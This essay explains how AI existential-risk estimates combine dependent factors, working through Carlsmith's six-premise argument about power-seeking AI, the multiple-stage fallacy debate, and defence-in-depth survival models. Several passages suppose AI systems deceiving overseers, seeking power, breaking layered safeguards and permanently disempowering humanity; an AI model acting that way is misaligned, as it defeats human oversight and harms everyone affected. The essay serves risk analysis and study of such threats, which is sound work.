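# How models of AI existential risk handle dependence between their factors

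## What dependence is and why it changes a risk estimate

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Researchers and forecasters who estimate the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause one have no past cases to count, so most split the question into smaller ones and combine the answers. Some list premises that must all be true for the catastrophe to happen; the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 argument has six. Others list protections that would all have to fail, or separate dangers, any one of which would be enough.

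The right way to combine the probabilities of several factors depends on how the factors are related. Two propositions are dependent when learning that one is true should change the probability of the other. Suppose the failure of one safeguard is a reason to expect the next one to fail too. An analyst who multiplies the two failure rates as if they were independent will then underestimate the probability that both fail. With several safeguards, the estimate can be many times too low.

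### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The joint probability of A and B, written P(A and B), is the probability that both are true. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B assuming A is true. The unconditional probability of B, written P(B), is its probability without any such assumption.

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, a 2022 essay on AI risk, illustrates the difference with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building AGI is feasible by some date, and an 80% chance that someone builds it if it is feasible. The chance that someone builds it is then 80% of 30%, or 24%. Quoting the 80% by itself would leave out the assumption that AGI is feasible.

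That multiplication is a small instance of the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The pattern extends to any number of propositions, with each new term conditional on all the earlier ones. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds whether or not the propositions are independent. A and B are independent when P(B|A) equals P(B), so learning that A is true doesn't change the probability of B. An analyst can multiply the unconditional probabilities only when the propositions are independent.

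Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. The mistake is to use an unconditional probability instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) makes this his first objection to multi-stage forecasts in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, where he argues that anyone estimating a later stage has to imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves a version of the point for software in which language models make one decision after another. Suppose each of two stages is guaranteed to err at most 5% of the time. The chance that both succeed is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, if the second guarantee holds among the cases where the first stage succeeded. An ordinary guarantee averages over all cases, so it only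 justifies adding the two error rates, which gives a slightly weaker lower limit of 90%.

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* claims that multiplying along a chain implies a single path of cause and effect. The essay's own numbers show that this is too strong. Its simple chain multiplies a 30% chance that AGI is feasible by an 80% chance that a feasible AGI gets built, which gives 24%. The essay then adds a second influence, the incentive to build AGI, with a 60% chance of being present. A feasible AGI gets built 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% of the time without it, which lowers the answer to about 17%. The two-step chain gives the same answer once the 80% is corrected: 60% of 90% plus 40% of 5% is 56%, and 56% of 30% is about 17%. Working through the causes is still useful because it gives a better estimate of that conditional probability.

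A medical expert wrongly assumed independence at the trial of Sally Clark, whom an English jury convicted of murdering her two infants. The expert took an estimate of how often sudden infant death strikes a family like hers (about 1 in 8,500) and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid because squaring works only if the deaths arise independently within families. The Society saw strong reasons to think they do not, since unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death much more likely after a first. Plus Magazine instead multiplied 1 in 1,303 for a first death by a rough 1 in 100 for a second death given a first, and got about 1 in 130,000.

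Dependence accounts for only part of that gap, but its effect is still large. Squaring 1 in 1,303 gives about 1 in 1.7 million, so replacing one of the two probabilities with the conditional figure accounts for a factor of 13. The different starting rate accounts for the remaining factor of about 43.

### A hard world and an easy world

If four protections against a disaster each have a 50% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

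Suppose the world is either "hard" or "easy", with equal chance, and nobody knows which. In a hard world, perhaps one where AI systems easily deceive their overseers, each protection fails 90% of the time. In an easy world, each fails 10% of the time. Each protection still has a 50% chance of failing overall, so examining them one by one would not reveal the dependence. But the chance that all four fail is 65.6% (0.9⁴) in the hard world and 0.01% (0.1⁴) in the easy one. That averages to 32.8%, more than five times the 6.25% chance if the failures were independent.

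The chain rule gives the same result. The first protection fails with probability 0.5. That failure raises the probability that the world is hard to 90%, so the second protection fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. After two failures the world is almost certainly hard, and the third protection fails with probability 0.89. The fourth then fails with probability 0.90. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 gives 33%. An analyst who used 0.5 for all four protections would be applying the chain rule with the wrong probabilities for the last three.

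Within either world, the failures are independent. If someone already knows that the world is hard, learning that the first protection failed doesn't change how likely they think the second is to fail. This is called conditional independence. The hardness of the world is a common cause, meaning a factor that makes several other factors more or less likely together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) traces the general idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He held that when two events happen together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that "screens off" one from the other.

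His example has the same structure as the hard and easy worlds. The two leads in a theatre troupe eat at the same restaurants. On 10% of nights the food is bad, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill. On other nights the chance is 10%. Each actor is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if the illnesses were independent.

Engineers have worried about dependent failures for decades. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) lists vibration, humidity, flooding, fire and a shared manufacturing history among the causes that can make several components fail at once, and notes that these common-cause failures often outweigh random hardware faults. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of common-cause failures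 in commercial nuclear power.

Something like a hard world also occurs in AI systems. Li studied a two-stage pipeline in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then names the variant of attack. The two stages' errors had an average correlation of about 0.30, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the errors always occur together. The dependence was about as strong when Li used a different model for each stage, which suggests that it came from traffic that is hard for any model rather than from a quirk of one.

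Adding one common cause to a model may not account for all the dependence between its factors. If two protections share both a hard world and a careless operator, they remain correlated through the operator even when the hardness of the world is held constant. Some dependence also comes from how events are defined rather than from any cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dartboard with a small region drawn wholly inside a larger one, so that a dart that hits the small region must also hit the large one. Li ran into this in an earlier design, where the second stage's label only renamed the first stage's label in all 20,958 samples. The strong correlation this produced had nothing to do with what the models had learned. Two premises in an argument about AI can overlap in the same way when they partly restate each other.

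### When nobody knows the dependence

Analysts often have a probability for each part but don't know how the parts are related. They can still work out how high or low the joint probability could be. Ferson and colleagues give the limits, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 to be the tightest possible. The probability that several events all happen is at most the probability of the least likely one. For n events, it is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

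If four protections each fail half the time, the chance that all four fail together is at most 50%, which happens if they fail on exactly the same occasions. The lower limit is zero, since the four probabilities add up to 2, and 2 minus 3 is negative. In real systems, one failure can make another less likely. Ferson and colleagues describe a pair of redundant safety systems in which one always activates first in response to a given kind of event. That system takes the wear, so the two may be less likely to break down together than independence would imply.

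Analysts can often at least rule out negative dependence. For the four protections, that narrows the range only slightly, to between 6.25% and 50%. Ferson and colleagues find that when analysts are unsure of the exact form of the dependence, the limits are often nearly as wide as if they knew nothing about it. They also reject assuming independence merely because there is no evidence about dependence. In this example, assuming independence gives 6.25%, which is the most optimistic figure in the range if dependence can only be positive.

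### Which way the error runs

Positive dependence makes events bunch together. It leaves the average number of failures unchanged and concentrates them on fewer occasions, so "all of them" becomes more likely and "at least one of them" becomes less likely. The four protections show both effects:

| How the four failures are related | All four fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.25% | 93.75% |
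| Hard or easy world | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| All fail together or none does | 50% | 50% |

Assuming independence when factors are positively dependent makes a risk estimate too low if catastrophe requires every premise to hold or every protection to fail, and too high if any one of several dangers would be enough. For example, four dangers at 10% each give a 34% chance of at least one if they are independent, but 10% if they always occur together. The estimate is also too high in an argument that humanity survives only if several things all go right, because a single failure is enough to bring disaster.

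The two errors also differ in size, since a modest correlation distorts the estimate much more in a model built on redundant safeguards than in one that adds up separate dangers. For the four dangers, the chance of at least one lies between 10% and 40% whatever the dependence, so the 34% estimate is at most about 3.4 times the true figure. The chance that four protections with a 10% failure rate all fail is 0.01% if they are independent and 10% if they always fail together, a thousand times more. Li works out a milder case, using the correlation from the security pipeline and two stages that each fail 5% of the time. The chance that at least one fails drops from 9.75% to about 8.3%, while the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to about 1.7%.

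With three or more events, positive correlation between every pair does not guarantee that the rule about direction holds. Li constructs two counterexamples, each with three events of probability 0.5 in which any given pair occurs together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence. In one, all three events occur together only 4% of the time, compared with 12.5% under independence. In the other, at least one event occurs 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% under independence. The rule holds under a stronger condition called association, which concerns the whole set of events at once. The hard-and-easy model meets this condition because a hard world raises every failure rate.

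Checking only neighbouring steps in a chain for dependence is riskier still. Ferson and colleagues point out that X and Z may be dependent even if X is independent of Y and Y is independent of Z. For example, three premises might each have a 50% probability, with the first and third true in exactly the same circumstances and the second independent of both. Each premise is independent of the one before it, but the probability that all three are true is 25%, double the 12.5% obtained by multiplying their individual probabilities. The chain rule avoids this error by making the third term conditional on both earlier premises.

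### Dependent events and dependent judgments

The dependence discussed so far is between events, such as the failures of two safeguards. People's judgments about those events can also be dependent, and the two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse.

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* includes an anecdote in which Abraham Lincoln declined to treat a second report as confirmation of a first until he knew where each had come from. The second report would have added evidence only if its source had reached the same result independently. Agreement between AI forecasters who have all read the same few essays calls for the same caution. A single person's estimates can also share an error. Someone who underestimates how capable AI systems will become may set every failure rate too low.

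Suppose two forecasters assess the same four protections. One gives each protection a 10% chance of failing, the other gives each 90%, and both regard the failures as independent. Across the two forecasters, the answers still correlate perfectly, because whoever gives the higher answer to one question gives the higher answer to all of them. The average of their final estimates is 32.8%, the same as the figure for the hard and easy worlds.

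Whether to believe that figure depends on why the forecasters differ. If one of them is right and a reader cannot tell which, then each failure would be evidence for the pessimist, and the reader should treat the failures as dependent. Nuclear risk analysts call dependence that arises from what the analyst knows "state-of-knowledge correlation", a term the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) uses in its guidance on uncertainty. But if the pessimist is just gloomy and gives high numbers to every question, the correlation between the answers comes from temperament and is not evidence about the safeguards.

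The reverse can also happen. Ten forecasters who all accept the hard-and-easy model would all answer 50% for each protection. Their answers would show no correlation because they would not vary, yet all ten would expect the failures to come together. Researchers cannot detect this by asking only for separate probabilities. They have to ask for the conditional probability that the second protection fails if the first has failed.

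## Chains of premises: Carlsmith's argument and the multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In it, he applied the chain rule to one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with their own goals take power from humanity by 2070.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (for advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. His six premises, with the probability he gives each, are:

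1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
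5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the separate premises.

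Every premise after the first carries a mark such as "| (1)–(3)", meaning that its probability assumes premises 1 to 3 are true. Carlsmith uses this assumption when he explains his estimates. He writes that the chance of a trillion-dollar failure "goes up a lot" once premises 2 and 3 hold, because developers are then probably building systems that would misbehave and that someone will want to deploy anyway.

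Restatements of the argument can easily drop the conditions. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates it with unconditional premises, and notes that Carlsmith's are conditional. This doesn't matter when discussing whether the premises are true, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities would give the wrong result. If no premise can hold unless the earlier ones do, Carlsmith's figures imply unconditional probabilities of 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The last is already the probability that all six premises hold. Someone who multiplied all six would get about 1 in 38,000.

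Carlsmith lists three ways a long chain of premises can mislead even when each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. People may struggle to imagine updating on those premises, so "the premises may get treated as less correlated than they are". They may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the answer. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false, so he describes his estimate as a lower bound. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%.

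### Trump's six stages

These worries are older than Carlsmith's report. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

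Yudkowsky named this pattern in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people defend their low answers by warning against the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a combination of events as likelier than one of its parts. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* says that Silver's 2% may have been reasonable in advance. It says he was more likely wrong to think that if Trump passed four stages, he would still have at best an even chance at each of the others.

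A simple model shows how a low initial estimate and a high later one can both be right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage 90% of the time, and a 95% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each stage 30% of the time. His chance of passing all six stages is 2.7%. If he passes the first four, the probability that he is strong rises from 5% to 81%, and his chance of passing the last two is 67%. An analyst who considered each stage separately would give him a 33% chance of passing each one. Multiplying those six chances gives 0.13%, about a twentieth of the correct figure.

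Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he adds that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that Yudkowsky offers only two cases in which the method failed. Those cases were picked because they looked wrong, so they can't show how often the method fails. One reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

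Another reader did find a weak point in Kaufman's chain. Kaufman's figures implied roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If both went well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also improve the odds of revival. Kaufman would then have had to revise most of his later probabilities because of a factor missing from his list.

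The charge that Carlsmith commits the multiple-stage fallacy combines two claims. The first is that his chain leaves out routes to catastrophe in which some premise is false. The second is that his later probabilities are too low because he did not update enough after assuming the earlier premises are true.

### Routes outside the chain

Carlsmith gives examples of catastrophes that his product leaves out. A developer might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy, or researchers might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) expects most of the missing probability to come from accidental deployment and from surprising violations of one clause or another. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

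In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland gives values for the six premises that multiply to 30%, and puts the probability of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%. Routes outside the chain therefore add 5 to 10 percentage points, between a seventh and a quarter of his total. Some of that added risk probably doesn't involve power-seeking AI, since people could misuse AI systems that work as intended, so the premises should miss a smaller share of the power-seeking risk that Carlsmith asks about.

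Carlsmith told Soares that he doubts the missing routes make up more than about half of the power-seeking risk. Almost any AI takeover scenario involves a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so premises 4 to 6 rarely exclude one. The missing routes are therefore mainly those in which catastrophe happens despite weak incentives or easy alignment. Even if they made up half of the risk, including them would only double Carlsmith's estimate, to about 10%. Soares's estimate is above 77%, so the missing routes can't explain most of their disagreement.

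Lifland also objects that the chain draws attention to a particular AI system, or set of systems, going wrong. He would rather ask how we could reach a stable state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. That state is hard to reach when there are many developers. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one does is 65% when their failures are independent, but only 10% when they all fail together. Lifland's point is stronger where developers fail for separate reasons, such as carelessness at one company, and weaker where they fail because alignment is hard for everyone.

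Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought that forecasting good outcomes in general would bring in too much else, including misuse, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI.

### Updating too little

Soares objects mainly to how Carlsmith's method handles conditional probabilities. He argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures. Soares thinks the probabilities should become more extreme along the chain, because if the first surprising steps have happened, there is probably some force that drives the rest.

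He found the same bias in himself. For a three-premise version of the argument, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for the six premises multiplied to only 69%. He gave the incentives premise and the final premise 100% each, so the two versions describe practically the same event, and the eight-point drop came from splitting it into six premises instead of three.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, develops this side of the objection and plays down the missing routes. It offers two reasons to expect too little updating. One is that a few broad beliefs shape a person's answers to several premises. Someone who expects AI abilities to jump abruptly will tend to think that alignment is hard (premise 3) and that AI could take over before anyone can respond (premise 5). Supposing that premise 3 is true should make abrupt jumps more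 plausible, which should in turn make premise 5 more plausible. In practice, people suppose the premise is true without updating the broad belief.

The other reason applies even to someone whose analyses of the premises share no assumptions. Suppose a trader bets against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer, using an unrelated analysis each time, and loses money on all three. She will hesitate to do the same with Boeing, even though her analysis of Boeing hasn't changed, because she has learned that the market prices stocks better than she does. Likewise, a sceptic who supposes that the first three premises have come true should put more trust in what the people who predicted them say about the fourth, even without understanding their reasons.

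The analogy with a trader who has lost three bets suits a firm sceptic better than it suits Carlsmith. He gave premises 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, so he would not be surprised if the first two were true, and only mildly surprised if the third were. He therefore learns less from supposing them true than someone who gave each of them 10%.

The post also cites correlations between the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, but those concern people's judgments and may not apply to the events themselves.

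### What logical induction adds

The LessWrong post backs its argument with a mathematical result based on *Logical Induction* (2016). That paper describes an idealised reasoner that sets a price between $0 and $1 on every statement in a formal language, as if running a market in which a share of a true statement is worth $1. The prices serve as probabilities. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. (The limit is polynomial time, a standard definition of efficient computation.)

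Let ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on be statements that an efficient program writes out one after another, all consistent with the reasoner's axioms. Let Pₙ be the reasoner's probabilities on day n. The result is:

Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

The proof combines two properties of logical inductors. Conditioning a logical inductor on new axioms produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. A logical inductor also learns to give high probability to any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can list, however hard the theorems are to prove. Treating the program's statements as axioms makes its next statement a theorem of that kind, so the reasoner comes to expect it.

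A run of correct claims is evidence that their source is reliable, even if the claims don't imply one another. An ideal reasoner eventually trusts that source. So even if two premises are logically separate, that doesn't justify keeping the second one's probability fixed when we suppose the first is true.

The result is of little use for a chain of six premises, because it describes what happens as the number of statements grows without limit and gives no rate. It doesn't determine whether five true premises should raise the probability of the sixth to 95% or leave it at 40%. It also concerns a reasoner whose computing time grows every day, so it is no evidence that people update too little. It doesn't favour pessimists either, since the reasoner would trust a program that wrote out an optimist's predictions just as much. The early terms in the product can be arbitrarily small, so the probability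 of the whole list can still be tiny.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith accepts that long chains can bias an estimate, but he argues that short ones can too. Using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold. As an example, he gave Soares the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. The prediction is a single sentence, but anyone estimating its probability should split it into parts. He thinks the skill lies in finding how many separate parts a claim really has. He also grants that if you did win the lottery on schedule, you should suspect the predictor of some strange foresight.

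If a hidden factor links several premises, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise. Silver, for example, could have asked whether Trump was a really effective campaigner, and then allowed for the chance that he would win even if he wasn't. For AI, the factors Carlsmith suggests are fast or concentrated progress, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about these subjects in general. He doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. But he said he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment.

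Carlsmith's appendix recasts the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much harder than building systems that are misaligned but attractive (35%), and deployed systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%. The alignment figure is lower than the original 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. He gives those incentives 80%, which implies a probability of about 15% for the alignment premise without them (80% of 40% plus 20% of 15% is 35%).

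Halving the number of premises left the answer almost unchanged, rather than moving it towards Soares's 12.5%. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because Carlsmith had tried to keep his figures consistent between versions and admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The shorter version also rules out fewer scenarios, so its probability should be at least the original 5.1%; it is slightly lower, but the difference is small enough to be rounding.

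The appendix also presents the argument as a list of ways humanity could avoid the catastrophe, with a total probability of about 95%. Soares replied that this only restates the 5%, because any one of the listed ways is enough for safety. He wanted an argument in which survival also requires several things to go right. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently (60%), and the chance of all three is 22.5%.

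Carlsmith found the example helpful but denied that survival needs all three conditions, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. If all three together guaranteed survival, and humanity had, say, a 30% chance of surviving with at least one missing, its overall chance would be about 46%. Like Carlsmith's chain for catastrophe, Soares's chain for survival leaves out some routes to its outcome.

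### Where the estimates part

The three sets of values allow a rough test of how much either objection matters.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 95% |
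| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's. Premises 4 and 5 together account for a factor of 3.5, premise 3 for a factor of 2.3, and the other three combined for 1.7. So the largest gap is late in the chain, where updating too little would cause the largest error.

But Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about the facts that bear on premise 5. Soares thinks that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He expects society to waste any warning it gets, as he thinks it did with COVID-19. Carlsmith thinks that a rogue system that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Someone who shares Carlsmith's view of warnings can give premise 5 a moderate probability without making a mistake in conditioning.

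The effect of updating too little is easier to see in one person's estimate. Suppose Carlsmith's values describe his main view, and he also gives a 10% chance to a rival view on which every premise has a probability of 95%. The rival view implies a 74% chance of catastrophe, so his overall estimate should be 90% of 5.1% plus 10% of 74%, or 12%. If he instead averaged the two views' probabilities for each premise and multiplied the averages, he would get 7.4%. That method keeps the weight on the rival view at 10% throughout, but the weight should rise to 31% once the first three premises are assumed true.

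In this example, the failure to update lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.6, less than the factor of two that Carlsmith would allow for missing routes. The figure would change if the rival view had more weight or were more extreme. If Carlsmith's first three values are right, however, correcting the last three can raise the product to at most 20.8%.

### Adding up several routes

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a way to include the missing routes without assuming independence. They write C for a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI brings about. They write E for an existential outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then:

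P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(E and not C)

The first term is the chain-rule product. The second covers existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, for example if people gradually hand over so much authority to AI that they can never take it back. The terms never count the same outcome twice, because C either happens or doesn't. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for either term, but they warn that leaving out the second amounts to assuming it is zero.

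The same identity works for Carlsmith's argument, with C standing for the truth of all six premises. The first term is his 5.1%. The second is the 94.9% chance that some premise is false, times the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe in that case. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for such cases, which implies that this conditional probability is roughly 1–2%. If it were 5%, the total risk would be about 10%. Lifland's figures, which cover every kind of AI catastrophe, imply a conditional probability of 7–14%. People who disagree about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out can debate this one probability instead of whether chains of premises are a fallacy.

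Overcounting becomes a danger when a model includes several routes to catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model with a later argument by Soares in which any one of several conditions can cause catastrophe. Another post there, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, warns of the opposite error to Silver's, in which a long enough list of routes can make almost anything look likely.

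The remedy is to count each route only where the earlier ones have not already led to catastrophe. Suppose misaligned AI has a 10% probability of leading to catastrophe, misuse 6% and gradual disempowerment 4%. Adding them gives 20%, and treating them as independent gives 18.8%. If a third of the misuse cases and half of the disempowerment cases overlap with routes already counted, the total is 10% + 4% + 2%, or 16%.

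Sienicki and Sienicki raise a similar problem about recovery. Suppose that after a catastrophe, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding each of three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. If the three are independent given the catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product, about 51%. Without that assumption, it can be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

They also point out that a safety measure that changes one term can also change another. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and a fifth of catastrophes are existential, so the existential risk through catastrophe is 2%. A measure that halves the chance of catastrophe might mostly prevent the recoverable ones. If 30% of the remaining ones are existential, the risk falls to 1.5%. An analyst who kept the old one-fifth figure would report 1% and overstate the benefit.

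### When news changes one premise

News about one premise can change the others in the same way. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, even the group member who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The largest single reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

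Such a system would very probably count as an APS system. Someone using Carlsmith's chain could therefore raise the probability of premise 1 from 65% to, say, 98% and keep the other probabilities the same. The product would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%.

But Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 covered every arrival date up to 2070, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. An early arrival leaves much less time. Lifland and colleagues write that companies "are not on track to align" such a system. Soares would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI arrived after 2070.

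Suppose the 40% for premise 3 is an average of 60% for early arrival and 30% for late arrival, with a one-in-three chance of arriving early. The news then raises premise 3 to 60% and the product to 11.6%. Society would also have less time to learn from smaller failures. If that raised premise 4 to 75% and premise 5 to 50%, the product would be 17%, more than three times the original figure. Only a small part of the increase would come from premise 1 itself.

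Besides leaving less time, short timelines could affect the later premises by changing whose predictions we trust. If the people who predicted fast progress also predicted that alignment would be hard, their success on the first subject is some reason to trust them on the second. The strength of that reason depends on what they had predicted. In the most aggressive forecast within the AI Futures Project, acceleration on the scale the group now infers had less than a 4% chance, so even its own members were surprised by how fast progress had become.

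Other effects could work in the opposite direction. Sienicki and Sienicki note that AI that speeds up research may also improve evaluation and defences. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if their forecast helps bring one about, it could lower the chance of a disaster. The net change in premises 3 to 5 is therefore debatable. Anyone who updates premise 1 but leaves those premises unchanged assumes that all these effects cancel out.

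## Layers of protection: how likely is it that all of them fail?

Some optimists argue that there are many ways for AI to go well and only one of them has to work. Developers might learn to align powerful systems. If they don't, they might still catch the dangerous ones, or governments might ban them first. A catastrophe requires every protection to fail, and multiplying their failure rates gives a small probability of that.

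*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog essay, makes this argument about alignment techniques. If a misaligned AI has to break N techniques, and each fails independently with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is pᴺ. (The essay's formula uses 1 − p instead of p, which gives the chance that none fails.) Ten techniques that each fail half the time would all fail about once in 1,000 cases. The essay says independence may be its weakest assumption, since a powerful enough AI might break all the techniques at once, but that an AI probably would not know exactly which defences it faced.

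Safety engineers call this strategy defence in depth. They often illustrate it with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice of cheese and each hole is a way for it to fail. An accident happens when the holes line up so that something can pass through every slice. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses this model in an update on technical safeguards, and says AI developers already practise defence in depth because each technique has flaws. Extra slices help less when their holes are in the same places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems write and test, likewise describes defence in depth as relying on independence.

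### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the Swiss cheese model to humanity's survival over the next few thousand years. The three philosophers count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. They describe four survival stories, each with its own main difficulty:

1. **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. But progress has been fast, and millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous enough.
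2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. But developers are in a race, and every major power would have to agree to stop.
3. **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. But AI systems and people would probably compete for resources and control.
4. **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity. But every safety mechanism depends on fallible people or devices.

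Writing T, C, A and O for the success of the four stories in that order, the probability of doom is:

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | neither T nor C) × P(not O | none of T, C and A)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives if the first lands heads, and tosses the next one only after tails. They work out the result for five imaginary forecasters:

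| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

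They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a forecaster has to be very confident in the stories to get below that. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance between them must give alignment and oversight at least a 75% chance between them, in the case where both plateaus fail, to bring the risk down to 5%.

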